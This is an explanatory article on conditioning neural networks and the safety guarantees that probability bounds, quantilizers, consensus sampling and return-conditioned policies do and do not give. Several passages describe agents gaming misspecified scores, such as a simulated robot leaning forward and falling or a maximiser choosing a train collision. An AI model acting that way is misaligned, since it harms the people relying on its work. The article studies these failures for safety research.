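# What conditioning a neural network along chosen axes can and cannot guarantee about safety

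## What does it mean to condition a network along an axis?

In machine learning, conditioning a neural network means fixing one quantity that its output depends on and letting the network determine everything else. This quantity, called the conditioning variable, may be a label in front of a text, a target score for a game-playing program, or an instruction in ordinary English. Engineers like the method because a single trained network can serve many purposes, and changing the setting takes almost no effort. The difficulty for safety is that an operator who fixes one axis, meaning one measurable dimension of behaviour, has not yet settled how the network will behave on any other axis.

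A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function reproduces the patterns in a body of examples. The trained network usually outputs a probability distribution over possible answers. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) give the example of asking for the capital of Australia. A well-trained language model puts most of its probability on Canberra and a little on Melbourne, Sydney, Perth and other cities. A program then draws from those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Repeating this procedure word by word gives every possible text x a probability p(x). The base distribution is the distribution over texts before anyone imposes a condition.

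Imposing a condition means moving to a conditional probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines as Pr(A | B) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(B). Suppose a company trains a support assistant on 100 old staff replies. If 40 are polite, and 30 of those are also accurate, the probability of accuracy given politeness is 30/40, or 0.75. The formula is undefined when Pr(B) is zero. A network will still produce output for a condition that never occurred in its training data, but the data then provide no basis for expecting any particular output. Coverage, meaning how often a requested value occurs in the data, therefore matters a good deal.

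A network that acts, such as a game player or robot controller, receives a state (what the world looks like) at each moment, chooses an action and collects a reward, which is a number. A trajectory is the record of a whole run. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. The return at some moment is the sum of the rewards from then on. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used a small route-finding task in which every step spent away from the goal earns −1 and arrival earns 0, so the return is minus the number of steps left.

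### Three routes to control

The most explicit way to control a network is to include the conditioning variable in its training. Keskar and colleagues trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, and began each passage with a control code, such as "Wikipedia", "Books" or "Reviews", to mark its source. The model learned p(x | c), the distribution of texts x given a code c, so a user could later choose the code. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider when the code was for horror stories, and wrote a satisfied customer's review when the code was for reviews.

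Within months, the same idea reached networks that choose actions. In December 2019, *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed giving the network rewards as commands to collect a certain amount within a certain time, instead of having it predict them. The training examples are labelled in hindsight. Between any two moments of a recorded run, the agent collected some amount of reward, so its actions in that stretch correctly demonstrate how to collect exactly that amount. A run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million such examples. In 2021, Chen and colleagues applied this approach to the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Their Decision Transformer reads a sequence of returns, states and actions and predicts the next action. When the model is used, the operator enters a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from the target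 as the agent earns it.

*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form. Let ω be an outcome, meaning any function of the trajectory, such as a place reached or a return earned. Training maximises the sum of log π(a | s, ω) over the recorded data, so that the policy π gives high probability to the action a that was taken in state s when ω followed. Conditioning on goals worked better in some domains and conditioning on rewards in others. Later work expanded the choices for conditioning, and *DT-JEPA* (2026) traces that expansion from returns to demonstrations, future states and other statistics of a trajectory. Whether such a policy delivers the requested outcome depends on conditions set out in a separate theorem.

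Conditioning a model with a prompt requires no special variable in training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as predicting text that the world might have produced, and a prompt as an observation that certain words exist. On this account, the model infers the hidden circumstances most likely to have produced those words, then uses them to predict what would come next. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) had already treated worked examples in a prompt as evidence from which the model infers a concept that the examples share.

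The same evidence can lead to different predictions, though, depending on what other information a model has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning a model on the news that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him may predict that he went home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area may predict that there was an earthquake. They add that one can condition only on observations, never directly on facts. For example, a camera image of a diamond in a vault is compatible with a thief having put a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, a prompt that describes the writer as a careful expert conditions the model on a document containing that description, which may be false because some people claim expertise to sell something.

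The remaining way to condition a network is to change its internal activations directly instead of its input. These activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes, layer by layer, between input and output, and at a given layer and word they form a vector h. Activation steering adds a chosen vector v while the network runs, so that h becomes h + αv. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes α as the strength of the intervention. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation over prompts that show some trait and subtract the average over prompts that do not. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) trace activation steering in language models to the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit whose value researchers could fix to push generated text towards a desired sentiment.

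### Why steering is an intervention

In probability terms, steering a network is an intervention, which is a different operation from conditioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intervention sets a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the other causal relations alone. In its example, someone who sees a low flame on a gas grill can infer something about the gas supply, but not if they have poured in kerosene and lit it with a match, because the flame then no longer depends on the gas. Hausman (2010), in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, explains that conditioning takes the probability distribution as given, whereas intervening changes it.

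The probability of an outcome given that we observe an action can differ widely from its probability when we force the action. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a woman named Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Eating bananas has no effect on her migraines. Yet the probability of a migraine given that she has eaten one is about 0.65, because the banana is evidence of the deficiency. If somebody makes her eat a banana whether or not she has the deficiency, the probability is 0.26, the same as her overall probability of a migraine.

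Ordinarily, the input and the weights determine a network's activation h. In steering, the operator adds a vector to h, and the later layers run on the result. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces the same internal state as steering does. Only countably many prompts exist, so they can produce only countably many states in a continuous space, and a vector added to one of those states has probability zero of landing on another. The proof assumes smooth activation functions of a common type and starting weights drawn at random from an ordinary distribution.

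That theorem concerns exact equality of internal states, and two different states can lead to the same sentence. There is also evidence that prompting and steering are related. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted one Bayesian formula to both. In it, examples in a prompt accumulate as evidence for a concept, steering shifts the prior belief in that concept, and the two effects add on a logarithmic scale. In five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of an 8-billion-parameter model on data not used in the fit. So one law may describe how both methods affect the trait under study, but that does not mean they affect everything else in the same way. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that prompts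 change the activations strongly at some words and hardly at all at others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce.

How steering affects the rest of the network depends on the downstream layers. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, and they distinguished two cases. In one, a vector v is added to the activation h, but the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W for which Wv = 0, so W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output does not change. In the other, the altered state can activate pathways that natural inputs do not, and can change behaviour that no one is monitoring. A bound derived from conditional probabilities assumes the distribution that the network learned, so it does not cover such states, and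 steering needs separate guarantees.

Setting a variable that the network was trained on may also be an intervention rather than conditioning. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings that omit what the expert knew. When the model sees the expert open box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. Asking for the prize as a target does not help. Every recorded game ended with a prize, so the request carries no information about which box to open, and the model still wins half the time. Ortega and colleagues remark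 that choosing a goal is itself an action, and that treating it as an observation leads to false conclusions about hidden circumstances. The problem disappears when the model can see everything the expert saw, because conditioning and intervening then give the same answer.

### Specified, unspecified and misspecified axes

If the company conditions the support assistant to give polite, short replies, politeness and length are the specified axes. Accuracy is an unspecified axis, because nobody chose either to set it or to leave it out.

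When the operator leaves an axis unspecified, the network falls back on what it learned, which need not be random or harmful. If the polite, short replies in the company's archive came mostly from experienced staff who knew the answer, requesting politeness and brevity will tend to raise accuracy, but it will tend to lower accuracy if they came from staff who were getting rid of a customer. Keskar and colleagues note that each of their codes traces back to a particular subset of the training data, and whatever else is typical of that subset comes along with the code. For example, their generated review of the knife ended with a rating of 4.0, which no one had requested.

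In their "Wikipedia" sample, the model continued a few words about anarchism in a faultless encyclopaedic tone, but wrote that Proudhon coined the term in his 1844 book *The Poverty of Philosophy*. Karl Marx wrote that book and published it in 1847 as an attack on Proudhon. The code set the register but left the accuracy axis unspecified, and the tone gives a reader no warning of the error.

An axis is misspecified when the operator sets it but its measured value differs from what the operator cares about. Suppose the company measures politeness by counting phrases such as "please" and "we are sorry". The assistant can score very well by apologising in every sentence, even though customers find this maddening. The control works as built, so controlling the phrase count more precisely would not bring the company closer to what it wanted.

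### Four strengths of assurance

Any guarantee about an axis covers some quantity, depends on assumptions, and leaves other things unconstrained. Guarantees also differ in strength, and arguments about safety often go wrong by treating a weaker guarantee as a stronger one.

The strongest kind of guarantee holds for every input. For example, a program that cuts the assistant off after 100 words guarantees that no reply is longer than that, whatever the customer writes, but it doesn't guarantee that the last sentence will be complete.

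A weaker kind of guarantee holds with high probability, and its meaning depends on what is random. "At least 99% of replies stay under 100 words" might refer to next month's questions, assuming they resemble last month's. That assumption fails when a customer deliberately tries to provoke a long reply. In the theorem of Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, the probability is over the network's random starting weights, and the prompts can be anything.

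Many results hold only on average. Ortega and colleagues point out that predicting by conditioning minimizes the usual measure of predictive error in expectation. A good average can still include extreme cases. If nineteen replies have 50 words each and a twentieth has 1,050, the average is 100. An outlier in length is a nuisance, but if the quantity is the harm done by a reply, the rare case may be the only one that matters.

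The weakest assurance comes from running tests and observing the behaviour. Test results are often the only evidence available, but they apply to new cases only to the extent that those cases resemble the ones tested. Even when they do, tests can miss rare failures. A network that fails on 1% of questions has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 300 random ones without failing. Most of what researchers know about conditioned networks comes from such tests. Chen and colleagues tested Decision Transformer on four Atari games, with three training runs for each, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Its average score in Breakout was 267.5, the highest of any method compared, with a standard deviation of 97.5 between runs. In Qbert it averaged 15.4, while the best rival method averaged 104.2.

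## If conditioning worked perfectly, what would it guarantee about everything else?

A conditioned network can fail by not meeting the condition, or by meeting it and still doing something bad. Test scores mix these failures together, so it helps to assume for now that the network always complies. Suppose that when the company asks for politeness, the support assistant draws only from the polite replies in the base distribution, in their original proportions. Replies can still go wrong on axes nobody specified, but elementary probability limits how often this happens.

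### The bound

Let B be a bad outcome, such as a reply that reveals another customer's address, and let E be the event that a reply meets the condition. The definition of conditional probability gives P(B | E) = P(B and E) / P(E). The replies that are both bad and polite are only some of the bad ones, so P(B and E) is at most P(B), and therefore

P(B | E) ≤ P(B) / P(E).

If 100 out of a million replies from the base distribution reveal an address, the rate is 1 in 10,000. A condition that 1% of the replies meet leaves 10,000 of them. At worst, those include all 100 bad replies, and the risk rises to 1%. A condition that only 1 in 100,000 meet leaves ten replies, and all ten could be bad. The formula then gives an upper bound of 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The bound is also useless for any other condition that is as rare as the outcome or rarer.

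The bound is useful because it holds for every bad outcome at once, including those nobody has thought of. The operator needs exact conditioning and some idea of how often bad things happen in the base distribution, but doesn't need a list of harms or a theory of how politeness relates to privacy. The exact risk is P(B) × P(E | B) / P(E), where P(E | B) is the share of bad replies that are polite, and the bound covers the worst case by setting that share to 1. If bad replies are polite as often as other replies, conditioning on politeness leaves the risk at 1 in 10,000, and if they are never polite, the risk falls to zero.

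Conditioning on more axes raises the ceiling, so the operator gets a weaker guarantee about the remaining axes. Suppose one reply in ten is polite, one in ten is short and one in ten is in Welsh, all independently. One reply in a thousand then meets all three conditions, and up to 10% of those replies could reveal an address.

The same argument covers costs of different sizes. Let C(y) be the cost of reply y, and suppose no cost is negative. The average cost under the condition is the sum of p(y)C(y) over the replies that meet E, divided by P(E). Extending the sum to all replies can only increase it, so

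average cost given E ≤ (average cost in the base distribution) / P(E).

If the base replies cost the company two pence each on average, a condition that 1% of them meet can raise that average to £2 at most, provided that no reply has a negative cost. Suppose instead that half the base replies gain the company £10 and half lose it £10, so the average cost is zero. If only the losing replies meet the condition, the average cost rises to £10, even though dividing zero by one half gives a limit of zero. A low average cost therefore gives no protection when it comes from large benefits cancelling out large harms.

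### Many outputs

A low ceiling on the risk of each reply doesn't guarantee a low risk over a year of replies. If each of N replies has a risk of at most r of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is at most N × r, whether or not the replies are independent. This follows from the union bound, a standard rule of probability that caps the chance of at least one of several events at the sum of their separate chances. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. On average it produces one harmful output a day, and if the queries are independent, a given day has about a 63% chance of at least one. If the assistant's risk is capped at 1 in 10,000 per reply, the union bound reaches 100% after 10,000 replies and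 no longer guarantees anything. With a cap of 1%, this happens after only 100 replies.

This reasoning works for harms that a single reply can cause. When a harm needs a combination of outputs, the factors for each output multiply. Suppose a fair coin is tossed twenty times and each toss is conditioned separately on heads. Each condition has probability one half, so conditioning at most doubles the probability of either result on a single toss. But a run of twenty heads, which has a probability of about one in a million in the base distribution, becomes certain. To bound harms of this kind, an operator has to treat the whole sequence as one output and let P(E) be the probability that every step meets the condition. In this example P(E) is also about one in a million, so the bound allows an outcome to become up to about a million times more likely.

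### The smallest change that enforces the condition

Many distributions contain only polite replies. Exact conditioning has a special place among them because it disturbs the base distribution least, in a sense that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence makes precise. For distributions p and a over outputs y,

KL(p‖a) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / a(y)].

This is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under p to its probability under a. It is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is infinite if any output is possible under p but impossible under a. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits.

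Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, give a short proof. Call the base distribution a, and let g be the result of conditioning it exactly on E. For every output that meets the condition, g(y) = a(y) / P(E), and all other outputs have probability zero. The ratio g(y)/a(y) is therefore always 1/P(E), which gives KL(g‖a) = −log P(E). Now take any other distribution p that always meets the condition. Wherever p puts any probability, a(y) equals P(E) × g(y), and substituting this into the definition gives

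KL(p‖a) = KL(p‖g) − log P(E).

Since KL(p‖g) is zero only when p is g, every alternative is further from the base than g is. g is 6.6 bits from the base when 1% of base outputs meet the condition, and 16.6 bits when 1 in 100,000 do.

Exact conditioning also keeps the relative odds of any two outputs that meet the condition. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model assigns the sentence that potatoes were first cultivated in South America 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences meet the condition, the ratio is still 100 afterwards. This is reassuring if the concern is that a constraint will distort what the model knows. But the smallest change need not be the safest. An assistant that always answered "Thank you for your message" would be polite and would never reveal an address, but it would be so far from the base distribution that it would be useless.

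Exact conditioning is hard to achieve in practice. The obvious method, rejection sampling, draws outputs from the base model until one meets the condition. Kim and colleagues wanted 30-token texts containing the word "amazing" from a model with two billion parameters (a token is a word or piece of a word). The base model used the word with probability 0.0023, so each success took about 435 attempts. Training a second model to approximate g, then rejecting its failures, raised the acceptance rate to 0.416 while keeping the texts close to exact conditioning. They also prove, on the standard assumption that P and NP differ, that for some easily checked conditions no efficient word-by-word model can reproduce g exactly.

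Methods that take less compute than exact conditioning can enforce the condition on every output and still break the bound. To keep a word out of a text, a program can delete it from the options at each step and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Kim and colleagues point out that this doesn't account for how likely a beginning is to lead to the word, as when a sentence about mosquitoes is heading for "malaria". Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a model's texts begin with mosquitoes, and of those 99% go on to "malaria" and 1% to some harmful advice, while the other half never mention either. Then 0.5% of all texts give the harmful advice, and 50.5% avoid "malaria". Exact conditioning raises the harmful share to 0.5/50.5, or about 1%. Deleting the word at each step raises it to 50%, because half the texts still begin with mosquitoes and the harmful advice is their only remaining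 continuation.

Prompting distorts the distribution in another way. Kim and colleagues told the model to use the word "amazing" and discarded the texts without it. In the remaining texts, the word clustered near the beginning, and the texts were more alike than under exact conditioning, with an average similarity of 0.488 compared with 0.365. The fact that every text meets the condition is therefore no evidence that the P(B)/P(E) bound holds.

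### An agent built on the bound

Jessica Taylor used the same inequality to design an agent in her 2016 paper on quantilizers. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), she was concerned about agents that maximise a score which leaves out something people care about. A program told to make money on the stock market, for instance, might crash the market in the process. A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the base probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser.

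A quantilizer conditions on the event that an action falls in the top share q, so P(E) = q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states as a lemma that the quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. In MIRI's examples, the limit is 10 times for the top 10% of actions and 100 times for the top 1%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple, where the choice is probably safe even though no single apple is known to be good.

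A maximiser has no such protection. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes a railway junction with four possible switch settings. The agent's scores agree with people's for three of the settings, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. A maximiser chooses the collision every time. If all four settings are equally likely in the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks at random between the collision and the setting people like best, so it causes a collision half the time, twice the base rate of a quarter. If only the base distribution changes, and it now comes from human signallers who cause a collision one time in a million, the quantilizer causes one at most two times in a million, even though its scores are still mistaken.

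*When to use quantilization* explains why an agent might choose in base proportions instead of mixing imitation with a little maximising. Raising the probability of any single action too far exposes the agent to a hidden cost on that action. If an agent takes an action 50 times as often as the base distribution does, and that action carries all of the hidden cost, the agent's expected cost is also 50 times the base cost. To guarantee an expected cost of at most 10 times the base cost, whatever the hidden cost is, the agent must keep every action at or below 10 times its base probability. The agent scores highest within that limit by quantilizing, which raises the highest-scoring actions to the full 10 times their base probability.

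The guarantee requires that the hidden part of the outcome be a loss and never a large benefit, for the same reason that the two-pence example needed costs that were not negative. Carey works through the cases. If there are no hidden benefits, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q, where k is the average hidden loss in the base behaviour. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss could reach 10, whereas imitation would keep it at 1, so quantilizing has the better guarantee only if it raises the score by more than 9. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large but hidden losses are limited, either plain imitation or plain maximising gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If both can be arbitrarily large, only imitation has any guarantee. MIRI reports a related weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very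 low expected utility. They also do badly in repeated games, as the twenty coin tosses would suggest.

Carey's experiments compared quantilizers with imitators and maximisers on three tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward when the real aim was to stay up and move along, and the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a driving task and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied, and Carey notes that even there it did not strictly cover the trained quantilizers, because they had only samples of the base behaviour to learn from and could only approximate the distribution they were supposed to follow.

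### When the base distribution is itself learned

The P(B) in the bound is the probability of B under the distribution the agent actually conditions. If that distribution is a learned imitation of careful people, the people's own record doesn't determine P(B). *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gap between the imitation and the people can be arbitrarily wide. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and an imitation presses it with probability 0.5%. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, because the KL divergence of the person from the imitation is under a hundredth of a bit. An agent that follows the imitation exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes does what the person never does. Conditioning can then raise the 0.5% further. If only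 1% of the imitation's behaviour meets the condition, the upper bound on the probability of pressing the button is 50%.

Cohen and colleagues expect such gaps in unfamiliar situations. An ideal imitator that has never seen a person in some situation must assign some probability to the person doing something simple and drastic there. They prove that, after an unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while staying within a modest KL divergence of this imitator, however well-behaved the people it learned from were. More training data reduces the problem only extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. The theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian learner that no one can build, but they also fine-tuned a language model to earn reward while staying close to a real predictive model, and found a milder form of the same failure.

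An operator with several models can weaken the assumption that any particular base distribution is safe. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) describe a program that picks one of k models at random, draws an output from it, and computes the probability of that output under every model. The program accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it gives no answer. They prove that, for every possible set of unsafe outputs, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If three of five models have an average risk of one in a million, then with s = 3 and R = 10 the overall risk is at most one in 100,000, even if the other two are malicious and nobody knows which they are.

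So R takes the place of 1/P(E), and the method again needs no definition of "unsafe". The safe models must agree often enough, or the method will mostly abstain, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The method also gives no protection on a prompt for which all the models are unsafe, and its guarantee covers one prompt at a time.

### What learning adds for rare labels

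Dropping the assumption that the network conditions perfectly brings in a further term. Suppose a network learns several labels, where label c makes up a share p of the training examples and the network's error on it is e. The average error ε is the sum of share times error over all the labels. None of the terms is negative, so p × e alone cannot exceed ε, and hence

e ≤ ε / p.

This is the central bound again, with "the network makes an error" as the bad outcome and "the label is c" as the condition. A network with an average error of just 0.1% can still be wrong on 10% of the examples with a given label, if that label makes up 1% of the data. In 100,000 examples, the network makes 100 errors, and 1,000 examples have that label. All 100 errors could fall among those 1,000.

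The ceiling is exact for the worst possible group. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves that when a classifier is either right or wrong on each example and has average error ε, the worst-off group with share α has an error of ε/α, or 1 if that is smaller. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average error over that group. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) covers a version with predefined subgroups. As α approaches zero, all the weight goes to the subgroup with the highest risk, and at α = 1 the subgroups keep their ordinary weights. The examples with a particular label may not be the worst group, so their error may be well below the ceiling, but the operator can't determine this from the average error.

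For a network that generates text, the two bounds combine. Take the error on a label to be the largest gap, over all possible outcomes, between the probability that the network gives an outcome and its true conditional probability. The network's risk of B on that label is then at most the true risk plus the error, which gives

risk of B given the label ≤ (P(B) + ε) / p.

With a base risk of 1 in 10,000, an average error of 0.1% and a label that applies to 1% of examples, the ceiling is 11%. It would be 1% if conditioning worked perfectly, and imperfect learning adds the other 10 percentage points. Removing every bad example from the training data would therefore lower the ceiling only to 10%.

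Rare labels also tend to be the ones an operator wants. If 1% of the archive's replies carry a label for exceptional care, the company will request that label for every customer, so the assistant's performance will depend entirely on a label that hardly affected the average error in training. A high target return is often a rare label too. The remedy is to measure the error separately on cases with the label, because a random sample of 3,000 test cases from the archive would include only about 30 of them.

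## When does a policy deliver the outcome it is conditioned on?

A target return conditions a policy on an outcome, which depends on luck as well as on the policy's actions. A policy can choose exactly the actions that preceded a return of 90 in its training data and still earn 40, because the runs that earned 90 were lucky. The bound P(B)/P(E) assumes that the condition holds, so it doesn't show whether a requested outcome will happen. Showing that requires a theorem about the policy and its environment together.

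### How a target becomes an action

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analyse the general method behind Upside Down Reinforcement Learning, Decision Transformer and RvS. The training data are recorded runs of a behaviour policy β, which could be a person, an older program or a mixture of several. Each run τ has a total return g(τ), and training minimises

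L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s, g(τ)),

where the sum covers every step of every run. This is the RvS objective with its sign reversed and the total return as the outcome, and nothing in it favours high returns.

To use the network, the operator supplies a function f that gives a target for each state, and the policy becomes π(a | s, f(s)). Usually the target decreases by the amount of each reward received, as in Decision Transformer. The operator must choose the initial target without knowing what is attainable, and often uses the highest return in the data.

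With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit them, Bayes's rule gives the resulting policy exactly:

π(a | s, f(s)) = β(a | s) × P(f(s) | s, a) / P(f(s) | s).

Here P(f(s) | s, a) is the share of runs that reached the target after β took action a in state s, and P(f(s) | s) is the share that reached it from s overall. The policy is therefore a reweighted version of past behaviour. If an action led to the target twice as often as average, its probability doubles, and an action that β never took stays at zero. The weight depends only on how often the action was followed by the target, so how badly it turned out on other occasions has no effect.

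### A limit on the shortfall

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions,

average target − average return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

H is the number of steps in a run. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed H. Luck is bounded by ε, meaning that at every step, the reward or next state departs from a fixed rule with probability at most ε. The starting state itself can be random. Coverage is bounded by α, meaning that from every starting state, at least a fraction α of β's runs earned exactly the target return. The target is also assumed to fall by each reward earned.

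A rough argument explains the H² and 1/α in the formula. Chance can change the outcome at any of H steps and reduce the return by up to H each time, which gives H². The 1/α comes from the general bound, because lucky events may be up to 1/α times as common among the runs that reached the target as among all runs.

For runs of 10 steps with ε = 0.001, if a tenth of the recorded runs reached the target return (α = 0.1), the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2, so a policy conditioned on a return of 8 will average at least 6.8. If one run in a thousand reached it, the limit is 100.2, which is useless because returns cannot exceed 10. The limit stops being informative once α drops to about 1%. It is also uninformative for runs of 100 steps with α = 0.1, where it is 120, more than the largest possible return.

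When ε is zero, the shortfall is zero for any positive α, which partly explains why the method did well in early tests. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) points out that the Atari games and simulated robots in the usual benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so, so an agent can succeed in them by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before.

The guarantee only limits how far the average return can fall below the target. Individual runs can fall much further short, and a policy can still overshoot. The guarantee also assumes an ideal learner. For a real one, Brandfonbrener and colleagues add a second term, (C/α)H²√(2L), where L is now the remaining prediction error, measured as a KL divergence, and C is the largest factor by which the policy visits any state more often than β did. In their finite-data version, this term shrinks with the fourth root of the number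 of runs, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

Coverage can be a serious obstacle even when luck plays no part in the outcome. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic problem with four states in which any target that would improve on β has a coverage of at most 10^(−H/2), or one run in ten billion for H = 20 steps. Dynamic programming, the older approach of estimating the value of each action and chaining the estimates together, avoids this problem because the data only has to contain the individual steps, not a whole successful run.

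### What luck does to a target

A lottery from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, here with ε = 0.1, shows the damage from luck most clearly. One action always returns 0.9. The other returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. In the data, β took each action half the time. Suppose the operator asks for a return of 1. The safe action never returns 1, so its probability under the formula is 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0. The policy therefore always gambles and averages 0.1, although the safe action would have returned 0.9. More data would not help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited amount. The theorem still holds, but with α = 0.05 it permits a shortfall of 2.2, which is more than the maximum return of 1.

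An operator who asked for a return of 0.9 would get it. In a variant of the game, however, no target achieves the best average return. The good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad action with probability 0.1, but β took the good action only 10% of the time. Returns of 1 in the data therefore came equally often from each action (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so a policy conditioned on 1 chooses each half the time. It averages 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and conditioning on it does worse.

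Ambitious targets thus tend to produce policies that take risks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such policies as choosing actions with a high upper tail instead of a high average. An opponent can have the same effect as chance, because a high return in the data may reflect a weak adversary, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes. An earlier remedy conditioned on the return against the worst-case opponent, but that return is accurate only when the game itself has no randomness.

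Paster and colleagues built a game in which the gambler can lose, rather than merely fail to win as in the lottery. One of its three actions always gives a reward of 1. Another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5, and the data contain all three equally often. A third of the runs that received 1 came from the losing gamble, so a policy conditioned on a reward of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17. A trained Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at the target reward that worked best. Luck alone causes the mistake here, whereas in the similar two-box game of Ortega and colleagues, the expert had information that the model lacked.

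### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues also prove that a policy trained this way reliably reaches a goal if and only if learning that a run reached the goal leaves the odds of each next state unchanged, given the states and actions so far. In the gambling game, "chose the safe action" meets this condition, but "earned 1" does not, because learning that a gambler earned 1 reveals that the gamble paid off.

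Their method, ESPER, sorts runs into clusters by what the agent did. One network assigns the clusters, a second tries to predict from them what the environment will do next, and the first learns to make the clusters useless for that prediction. ESPER then labels each run with the average return of its cluster, so lucky and unlucky gamblers get the same label. It scored the maximum of 1.0 on the gambling game. On the same scale, it scored 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent that moved partly at random, while Decision Transformer scored 0.80. On the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and Decision Transformer scored 0.57.

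*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) takes a related approach. Its starting example is a choice between a 1% chance of 100 and a certain 10. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 takes the long shot and averages 1. The method replaces the return with z, a learned summary of how the run went. Given the history up to a given step and the action taken there, z must have zero mutual information with the reward that follows and with the next state, meaning that knowing z does not reduce uncertainty about either. So z can record that the agent took the long shot, but not that it paid out. A further network estimates V(z), the average return of runs with summary z, and the program conditions the policy on the candidate z with the highest estimate. In the example, V is 1 for the long shot and 10 for the certain payment, so the policy takes the certain payment.

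Yang and colleagues prove that a policy conditioned on z then earns V(z) on average, a consistency that return targets lack. The proof assumes that the constraints hold exactly, that the estimates of V are right, and that the recordings come from an environment with the same probabilities as the one where the policy will act. In practice, training replaces the two constraints with a penalty that another network estimates, so some information about luck can leak into z. The guarantee again covers only average return, not how the policy earns it.

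Yang and colleagues raise an objection to ESPER that applies to every method using a return as its label. Two very different behaviours can have the same average return, and a policy conditioned on that return will mix them. If one is careful and the other reckless, the operator cannot ask for only the careful one.

### Giving the policy a cost target

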